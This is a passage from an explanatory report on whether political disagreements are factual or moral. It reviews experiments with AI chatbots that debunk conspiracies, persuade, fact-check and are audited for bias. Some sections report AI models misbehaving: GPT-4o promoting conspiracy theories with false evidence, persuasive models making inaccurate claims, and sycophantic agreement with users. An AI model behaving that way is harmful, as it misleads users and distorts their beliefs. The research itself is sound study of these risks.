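After one piece of evidence, all three have moved the same way by similar amounts, so Ana and Cara are each still about as far from Ben as they were at the start. After five, Ana agrees with Ben, while Cara is exactly as far from him as she was at the start. Most experiments resemble the second row, because participants read one message. Researchers would need to give people much more information to find out which of their disagreements would disappear, as Ana and Ben's did.

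Coppock thinks the gaps that exist before an experiment come mainly from what people's groups tell them to support and from years of receiving different information. If so, much of the gap comes from loyalty or from different factual beliefs, and it could shrink if both sides had the same sources for long enough, though an experiment with one message cannot show this.

### Estimating what an informed public would want

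Nobody can teach a whole population everything relevant to a policy, so the political scientists Larry Bartels, Martin Gilens and Scott Althaus have tried to calculate how that knowledge would change people's opinions. They use versions of the same method. They take a survey that measures both political knowledge and opinions, and model how opinions vary with knowledge among people who are otherwise similar, for example in age, income and education. They then predict what everyone would want if they knew as much as the best-informed people like them.

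Suppose half the people in the city are young renters and half are older homeowners, and three quarters of each group are poorly informed about housing. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | Support for the cap among the poorly informed | Support among the well informed | Support now | Predicted support if all were well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young renters | 70% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
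| Older homeowners | 30% | 40% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Whole city | 50% | 45% | 48.75% | 45% |

Support in the whole city would fall by less than 4 points, but the gap between renters and homeowners would shrink from 32.5 points to 10. Looking only at citywide support would therefore understate the effect of ignorance. With other numbers, the gap could grow if knowledge helped each group see where its interests lay.

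The main objection is that well-informed people differ from their neighbours in ways the survey did not measure. Suppose some young renters trust economists, and this leads them both to read about housing and to oppose caps. Teaching the same facts to renters who distrust economists might then change nothing, and the predicted fall from 65% to 50% would not happen. Well-informed people also tend to know what their party supports, so the method can attribute to knowledge an effect that comes from party loyalty.

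Experiments can partly check this kind of inference. An earlier survey analysis had found less support for the estate tax among people who thought most families paid it, and the experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues confirmed that correcting this belief raises support. People who overestimated the number of immigrants were more hostile to immigration, but correcting them made no consistent difference. The correlation between belief and opinion was therefore a good guide to what informed people would want on the estate tax, but not on immigration.

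### When values shape factual beliefs

Beliefs can also follow from attitudes. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto argued in 2013 that people's moral judgements shape what they believe about the facts. Someone who thinks a policy is wrong in itself may come to believe that it also fails, so she doesn't have to choose between her principles and good results. Hopkins and colleagues similarly suspect that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give estimates that fit their dislike. That would explain why a correction changed people's estimates but not their attitudes.

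A researcher could test this by reversing the usual experiment and giving randomly chosen people a purely moral argument, such as that a tenant of twenty years has earned the right to stay. If they then forecast a smaller risk of a shortage than people who weren't given it, the argument has changed a factual belief.

Suppose Cara's extra concern for tenants lowers her forecast from 0.8 to 0.4. Her score is then 12 − 4 = +8, and she is 12 points from Ben. If she accepts 0.8, her score falls to +4 and the gap shrinks to 8. By the definitions used here, the 4 points that disappeared were factual disagreement, even though her values produced them. But her concern for tenants remains and could lower her forecast again after the experiment.

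Cara's values might change as well. If she gave tenants so much weight partly because she thought a cap wouldn't leave anyone else without a home, she might give them less weight once she expected a shortage. The remaining gap of 8 points would then shrink too, and a researcher who had treated her weights as fixed would have overestimated the value disagreement. To check, the researcher could ask her again a month later what she expects to happen to supply, and what she would want if the chance of a shortage were 0.2 or 0.8.

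## Experiments in which people talk with an AI

In most of these experiments, people read one message and couldn't reply. When someone talks with an AI, she can say why she doubts a fact, and the AI can respond to her reason.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether talking with an AI could change the minds of people who believed conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists thought evidence could not persuade. In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, which each person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then spent three rounds arguing against the theory with each person in a randomly chosen group, responding to the evidence that person had given. It talked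 with the others about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

People's belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first group, belief had not changed significantly ten days or two months later. Talking with the AI also led to a drop of about 11 points in belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. This was a hard test, because Graham and Yair had found that people who confidently held that belief tended to keep it. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by about 6 points.

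A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the MK Ultra experiments, and the AI did not lower their belief. This suggests that people were responding to evidence and not just giving in to the AI, though there were too few of these participants to show much.

Most people did not abandon their theory, though. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry, and thinks the longings that attracted them to it remain. If so, people might replace one theory with another. But participants' average belief in 15 other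 conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, and most of this drop lasted at least two months.

An AI can lower belief in conspiracy theories even when it has few facts to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar conversations held in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with a control group, and by about 6 compared with people who read a list of the known facts. The public knew almost nothing about Trump's attacker, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and urging people to wait for more information.

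The effect did not reliably differ between Republicans and Democrats, which fits Coppock's account of parallel updating. Evidence that it carried over to later events was mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the AI about the first had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. After an attack on a church in Michigan, people who had talked with it about Kirk's death were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy.

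An AI can also affect whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then change their own ratings. Some also saw a message from an AI, tailored to them and based on news articles. This group moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for people who saw only other participants' answers. (A table in the paper swaps these figures, but the text supports this reading.) About 70% chose to follow the AI at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate. So an accurate source might make discourse less fragmented, if people on both sides will follow it.

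### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

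Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values worked less well than this basic instruction. Personalisation, such as showing the model a person's explanation of her view beforehand, added less than half a point on average. The AI in the 2024 conspiracy experiments may therefore have succeeded mainly because it had so much relevant evidence.

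The models were often less accurate when they gave more facts. Across all the conversations, 81% of their claims were accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies, but 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up didn't have that effect. They were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

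*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had practice, training and cash prizes for persuading others. These people included debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

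| Persuader | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI's help | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Whether people thought they had been lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

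These changes of opinion faded more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. Changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in policy opinions, but the experiments also differed in participants, topics and AI models.

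Even a short-lived effect can matter if people act on it quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues as evidence that conversations with an AI can shift voters' preferences. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. If a city asked people about a rent cap just after they talked with an AI, it would record their opinions when the AI's influence was strongest.

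### When hostility falls and positions stay

Other experiments used an AI to change how people feel about their opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) noted that Americans expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. They predicted that conversations breaking this expectation would reduce polarization most.

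In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a summary of that position, how much they thought each party would agree with it, and how warm they felt towards each party. Then they exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot playing a Democrat or a Republican, which either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk with a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

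For comparison, the researchers had other people talk with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, because most political conversations are like that. Before the conversations, people felt 47.5 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and thought the parties were 49.5 points apart on the issue.

| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in the perceived gap on the issue | Main reason |
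|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 | People felt colder towards their own party and further from it |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 | People felt warmer towards the other party and closer to it |

Participants did not measurably change their own positions, but they were rating a summary of something they had written minutes earlier and may have been reluctant to disown it.

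The first result in the table is a doubtful improvement, because affective polarization fell mainly as people came to like their own side less. The second looks better, but the chatbot would have agreed with any position the participant took, so its agreement wasn't evidence of what real members of the other party think. Since false polarization is common, the conversation may have given people a more accurate picture of the other party, but it could also have misled someone whose picture was already accurate. Markant and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people real survey answers.

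When a chatbot from the other party disagreed with people, the warmth gap also shrank, by 3.0 points. This effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, and they suggest that the chatbot's polite tone may have caused the effect. When they surveyed people again at least four weeks later, the only effect left was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them thought their party was further from their position.

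Participants' positions did move in another experiment. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with an AI about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Half argued for their own view while the AI opposed it, and the others had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it. The AI either debated to win or discussed the issue more cooperatively. Another 58 people wrote essays without an AI.

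People who argued for their own side moved further towards the opposing position than those who argued against it, and their feelings about people on the two sides became more alike. This surprised the researchers, because classroom studies had suggested that playing devil's advocate would work better. A cooperative discussion reduced hostility more than a debate did among people who argued against their own view, but the style of discussion made no significant difference among those who defended their own view.

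In the two weeks after the first session, the devil's advocates' general tendency to take other people's perspectives rose slightly. This evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis and few of the essay writers returned for comparison. Among people who had argued for their own side, the drop in hostility had disappeared by the second session, but it might have lasted for the original issue, since the second session was about a different one.

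The AI argued the other side to people who defended their own view, which probably explains why their positions moved. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes of position could explain only about 15% of the extra reduction in hostility, so most of it seems to have had another cause.

In the rent thread, if a conversation corrected Ben's belief that Ana wants to punish landlords, he might stop being angry and still oppose the cap. The conversation could still have worked even if his vote didn't change, and a friendlier thread would not mean that he and Ana now agreed about the cap.

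### Factual beliefs and moral judgements

The conspiracy experiments measured beliefs about what happened, and the political persuasion experiments measured opinions on policy. Neither set shows whether an AI changes people's values as easily as their factual beliefs. An AI can apparently change moral views to some extent. Hackenburg and colleagues support this by citing *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett.

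Facts persuaded people better than moral appeals did, but this does not show that policy disagreements are mostly factual. The models may have been bad at moral appeals. People may also treat a large number of claims as a sign that a case is strong, without taking in any particular fact. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot rule out this second explanation.

A better test would randomly assign people to talk with an AI either about how a rent cap would likely affect housing supply or about what a city owes to tenants and newcomers. Before and after the conversation, everyone would forecast supply and say whether they would want the cap if a shortage were certain. In the rent model, the conversation about supply could change Ana's vote but not Cara's. If Cara changed her mind after the conversation about what a city owes, while her forecast stayed the same, the AI would have changed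 her values, or at least how she applies them. Researchers could then compare how large the two effects were and how long each lasted.

### Informed views and induced views

An AI that elicits people's views can mislead them as well as inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of their experiments.

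| AI model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | Distance between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 25.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 24.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 15.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. One person began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. His confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o gave him false evidence, then fell to 10% after it corrected itself. Newer models may be harder to misuse this way, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

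Checking the accuracy of an AI's claims is therefore necessary but not enough. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o made far fewer false claims, yet it still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Some of its claims were still wrong, but an AI can also mislead by choosing which truths to mention. For example, it could support the rent cap by describing only the cities where housing supply didn't fall.

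*Balanced arguments* would help with this. The last column of the table shows how much people's final beliefs depended on which side the AI took. A researcher could measure the same thing for the rent cap by having the AI argue for it with some people and against it with others. If the two groups ended up far apart, the AI's choice of side would have strongly influenced their views. Each group should then hear the opposite case, so the researcher could see whether the gap closed. A small gap would be reassuring only if people had learned something, because there would also be no gap if everyone ignored the AI.

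An AI that takes no side can still distort people's views by telling them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. Kim and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but their participants were most satisfied, and most willing to have similar conversations again, when the chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. In the first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, people rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and no more biased. A company that trained its AI to earn high ratings could end up rewarding sycophancy.

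Flattery could make a factual disagreement look like a conflict of values. Suppose an AI reassures Ana and Ben about what they already believe, so that she lowers her estimate of the probability of a shortage from 0.2 to 0.1 and he raises his from 0.8 to 0.9. Her score for the cap rises to +3 and his falls to −5, so the gap between them grows from 6 points to 8, although their values are still identical. Researchers could detect flattery by comparing what the AI told people on opposite sides. The AI should give Ana and Ben the same forecast, even if it explains the forecast differently to each of them.

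*Persistence* is another useful sign, because a lasting change is less likely to reflect only politeness or the mood of the conversation. But a false belief might last as long as a true one. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories could not test this because the researchers corrected the false claims straight afterwards. A well-informed opinion might also fade because people forget the facts behind it or hear new arguments.

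A researcher could also check for *later endorsement*, which means the person still endorses her new view once she knows how she came to hold it. After the AI promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and the AI then rebutted its own false claims. In the first two experiments, average belief in the theory fell below its starting point. This suggests that many people did not endorse the view the AI had given them. But the correction also came from an AI, so they may have deferred to whatever it told them last.

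A stronger test would question Ana without the AI. A week after the conversation, a researcher could give her the transcript, with errors marked and a list of important evidence the AI had left out. Ana would then explain in her own words why she supports or opposes the cap and give the best argument for the other side. If she still held her new view and could defend it against that argument, the city would have much better reason to count it as hers.

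## Whether people trust an AI that corrects them

A transcript with the errors marked will help Ana only if she trusts whoever marked them. If she doesn't, she could read all the evidence on supply and keep her old forecast. Her dispute with Ben would then look like a clash of values, even though it would still be about facts.

Suppose three of Ana's neighbours, Gus, Hana and Ivy, share her values and give equal weight to sitting tenants and future renters. Each puts the chance that the cap will shrink supply at 0.3, so each supports the cap with a private score of 4 − 3 = +1. An AI then tells all three that supply will shrink. If *r* is how often a person thinks the AI is right about claims like this, her new probability should be

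*0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7(1 − r))*

| | How often they think the AI is right | New probability of a shortage | New score for the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 90% | 0.79 | −3.9 |
| Hana | 50% | 0.30 | +1.0 |
| Ivy | 30% | 0.16 | +2.4 |

Gus now opposes the cap and Ivy supports it more strongly than before, though they started with the same values and the same forecast, received the same message, and made no logical errors. Hana thinks the AI is no better than a coin toss, so she learns nothing from it. Ivy thinks it is wrong more often than right, perhaps because she believes landlords' groups shaped its training data, so she takes its answer as evidence for the opposite. If the AI repeated the message and they counted it as separate evidence, their forecasts would move further apart, with Gus's rising to 0.97 and Ivy's falling to 0.07.

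People can also lose trust in an AI because of what it tells them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a shortage, and that the AI is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. If the AI tells her there will be a shortage, she raises her estimate of that chance to 50%, but her confidence that the AI is the more accurate kind falls from 50% to about 40%. An AI that starts with a surprising correction will therefore be trusted less when it makes the next one, even if the first was true.

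### What a warning of bias does

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, changed how much people trusted an AI and measured what happened. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that the researchers classed as misconceptions because they conflict with the consensus among orthodox academic economists:

- Limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing.
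- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- An immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to talk each person out of one of these beliefs. It was told to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence. Beforehand, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning, along with true information about Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman could be linked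 to either party because he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%, and the general warning made no measurable difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people reversed their view completely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning.

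DiGiuseppe and Robison then had another AI model compare the transcripts in pairs. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side against a hostile source, much as in identity-protective cognition. A more charitable explanation is that people have good reason to question a source harder when they hear it may be biased.

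The warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's own party, which counts against the charitable explanation. If a Republican who supports rent control has just read that ChatGPT leans left, ChatGPT ought to be more believable when it argues against rent control, because it is going against its supposed lean. Participants in this position seem to have discounted it anyway.

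Still, people who got the strongest warning moved 72% as far as people who got none. On average they moved towards the AI's position, like Gus, rather than away from it, like Ivy. But this was one short conversation, and someone who hears every day from politicians she admires that the AI is against her might discount what it says far more. Some of the "misconceptions" also include a value judgement, such as what the government *should* do in hard times, so part of the change may not have been about facts.

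### Fact-checkers that take a side

Politics mattered less in an experiment on news headlines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes how 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The researchers built two chatbots. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* and wrote from a left-leaning point of view. The other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and wrote from a right-leaning point of view. In the first study, everyone used both chatbots, on different headlines. In the second, people chose one.

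| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's trust in a headline followed the chatbot's verdict, whichever side the chatbot was on and even when the verdict was wrong. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised that trust.

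The chatbot's politics made a difference in one situation in the first study. When a chatbot that people saw as far from their own politics correctly confirmed a headline that suited the other side, their trust rose less, which is sensible. Suppose a chatbot confirms 90% of true headlines, but also 30% of the false ones that flatter its side and 10% of the false ones that embarrass it. Someone who gives a headline a 30% chance of being true should, after the chatbot confirms it, raise that to 56% if the headline is flattering and 79% if it is embarrassing.

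The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why politics mattered more in the first. The headline readers had to work out the chatbot's politics from a list of outlets and coloured labels on its sources, and nobody told them it was biased against them. Most of them probably cared less about a recent headline than DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did about immigration or trade. Both chatbots also cited fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which may have made them look less partisan. He and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a verdict, so some people may have changed their ratings because they thought they were supposed to.

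### Whether the distrust is earned

Gus, Hana and Ivy can't all be right about the AI. Several organisations tested chatbots in 2026, many with the American midterm elections in mind, and most had some stake in the outcome.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that has studied how propagandists influence chatbots, ran one of the more careful tests. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots how to vote in ten states. They picked states with recent changes or controversies, so the questions were harder than usual. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something important, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. The report recommends that governments encourage independent testing of AI models, which the institute does.

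Forum AI, a company founded by a former head of news at Meta, judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on news and current events. About 30% contained a factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The company's most quoted figure, that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, also counts political slant and citations of foreign state media. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that factual errors alone affected nearly 36% of election answers. Forum AI sells evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it gains if chatbots look unreliable. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Forum AI's investors include the venture fund of Perplexity. Perplexity makes a rival chatbot that was not tested.

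The research organisation Just Facts asked four chatbots 100 questions designed to draw out falsehoods popular on the left or the right, to find out whether the chatbots' political bias makes them wrong. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports the results, citing Fox News.

| | Accurate and complete on voting (de la Fuente and colleagues) | No factual error on news (Forum AI) | Correct on falsehoods of the right (Just Facts) | Correct on falsehoods of the left (Just Facts) |
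|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | 91% | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 84% | 75% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 64% | 59% | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 66% | 57% | 73% | 84% |

The organisations behind the first two columns have different interests and asked different questions, yet ChatGPT leads in both columns, Gemini is second, and the other two are well behind. This agreement makes it less likely that either organisation manipulated its results. The last two columns suggest that Grok's errors lean right and the others' lean left. Forum AI found the same pattern. ChatGPT's failures of neutrality leaned left about 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left.

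But an audit also depends on trust, because somebody has to decide which answers are correct. All four chatbots told Just Facts that the rate of violent crime in 2023 was near its lowest in 50 years. Just Facts counted this as a falsehood of the left, citing Justice Department figures that showed a 37% rise between 2020 and 2023. Both statements could be true if crime rose from a very low point. Someone who thinks the chatbots were right about this will doubt the 75% figure too.

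The Brennan Center for Justice tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. The center works closely with election officials and has criticised the Trump administration's cuts to election security. Its vice president, Lawrence Norden, describes the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as believers and kept pushing, and every chatbot disputed every theory, although half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly found that no chatbot affirmed misleading claims about elections more than 4% of the time.

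NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, has published less favorable figures. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, partly because the earlier chatbots declined to answer most questions about news and politics. However, NewsGuard also worked with the American broadcaster NPR to compare chatbots with ordinary search results, using questions about 30 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed less often than search results did. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions.

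Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories. Most of the researchers work at Stanford, and two work at Together AI, an AI company. The best chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. But when the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%, and the worst accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

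So Gus's 90% is about right for the best chatbots on clear questions, and they may do better on well-known conspiracy theories. Hana's caution makes sense for local rules, breaking news and questions that contain a mistake. None of these tests supports Ivy's view that a chatbot is wrong more often than right on a clearly worded question. But the tests only cover facts that somebody could look up. Whether a cap will shrink supply in this city is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

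### When each side has its own AI

Warnings like the ones in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment are already part of American politics. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and that December Reuters reported that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure its political bias. Elon Musk, who owns X and the company that makes Grok, has blamed "woke" training data for the left-wing bias he sees in AI. Prominent Democrats have worried that AI repeats human prejudice, and some left-wing organisers have urged people to give up ChatGPT. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

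Measuring an AI's bias might reassure people if both parties accepted the measure. If one party's government decides what counts as neutral, its opponents may distrust an AI because the government approved it.

People are turning to chatbots to settle arguments. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, describes a poll of voters who had used AI for political information, or might. When asked what they would use it for, 43% said fact-checking. On X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand found growing demand for this in both parties, but Republicans tended to ask Grok instead of the more neutral Perplexity.

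When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals took the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. These choices did little harm in the experiment, because both chatbots had to consult fact-checkers where they could and both labelled most headlines correctly. But if one AI is right 90% of the time, another is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, two groups that followed different AIs would disagree about roughly 22 of every 100 headlines.

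Outside an experiment, two AIs need not use the same fact-checkers. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering the same questions about events drew on substantially different sources, and users could not see this. Discourse could therefore fragment further even if every user asked an AI before posting.

### Why reasonable people can distrust a good source

Nobody can personally check everything about housing supply, so Ana has to rely on informants. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to reject an informant.

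C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes between an *epistemic bubble*, whose members don't hear from the other side, and an *echo chamber*, whose members have learned to distrust it. Giving people missing information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because members have been warned that outsiders will contradict them and take the contradiction as confirmation. If Ana has never seen the studies on supply, she is in a bubble, and an AI can help by showing them to her. Ivy is in something more like an echo chamber. Nguyen stresses that a person can be in one without being lazy or irrational, since she may reason well from what people she trusted have taught her.

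Regina Rini argues that it can be reasonable to give more credence to people from one's own party, because shared values are a reason to think they will judge what matters in much the same way. This argument works best for claims that mix fact and value, such as the claim that a landlord treated a tenant badly. It works less well for the number of homes built last year, because caring about tenants doesn't make anyone count homes more accurately. But Ana might still prefer to get her information from a tenants' group, because it will tell her about evictions as well as building, while an AI could accurately answer every question about supply without mentioning evictions.

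Neil Levy thinks that people who hold badly mistaken beliefs are often responding sensibly to misleading signs of whom to trust. If he is right, teaching Ivy to reason better would do little, and changing the signs would help more. This would also matter for measuring values, because rejecting an AI's facts doesn't always show a value disagreement. The person may be protecting a value, but she may instead be showing loyalty or correctly applying a rule about informants that she learned from bad ones.

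### What might make an AI easier to trust

The simplest remedy is for the AI to give sources that people can check. Ivy could then verify a claim without relying on the AI. But when Just Facts checked 419 sources cited by four chatbots, it judged only 46% of them valid. It found that 104 were web pages that did not exist and 77 did not support the claim. Norden says many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to government pages that the administration had taken down.

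Even a working link can lead to a misleading source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test in which 48% of 168 answers cited a site that looked like local news but belonged to a partisan network, and only one answer mentioned this. Claude had the best sources in Forum AI's test but still made an error in 41% of its answers. Ivy may also distrust the source as much as she distrusts the AI. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' dislike of sites such as Snopes may explain why they still trusted some true headlines less than liberals did after talking with the chatbots.

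Links give people a way to test an AI on questions they can already answer. Suppose Hana thinks an AI is right either 90% or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. If she checks five of its answers about her own street and all five are right, the odds that it is the more accurate kind rise from 1:1 to about 19:1. People seem to form opinions of AI in roughly this way. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) found that personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust in about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI. But an AI can be reliable about bin collections and slanted about rents, so the questions Hana checks should be as close as possible to the one in dispute.

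Another remedy is to show people what their opponents accept. *Community Notes*, a system on X, lets users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. X doesn't publish the corrections with the most votes. It looks for ones that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, the system tries to predict each rating as

*helpfulness of the note + (position of the rater × position of the note)*

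The system estimates raters' positions from patterns in their past ratings, without asking anyone's party, and publishes notes that score high on helpfulness. For example, suppose 80 raters usually side with tenants (position +1) and 20 with landlords (position −1). One note accuses landlords of lying, and all of the 80 like it but none of the 20 do. Another note gives the number of building permits, and 70% of each group like it. A simple vote would favour the accusation, 80% to 70%. But the formula scores the accusation 0.5 for helpfulness, because half of its appeal depends on the rater's side, and the note on permits 0.7.

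An eliciting AI could test its factual summaries this way before showing them to the public. Ivy would then know that people who usually agree with her had accepted the summary. But if the two groups disagree about every claim on supply, no summary passes, and people get none where they most need one. Opponents can also agree on something false. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's initial sample, 93% of people held at least one of the six economic misconceptions, so a popular mistake could pass easily. Use of Community Notes fell after Grok and Perplexity began answering questions on X, according to research that He and colleagues cite, though this doesn't show that the chatbots caused the fall.

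The city could also let each side choose its own informant. Suppose Gus trusts one AI and Ivy trusts another that her tenants' union runs. Each thinks their own AI is right 90% of the time and the other is right 30% of the time. Both still start at 0.3.

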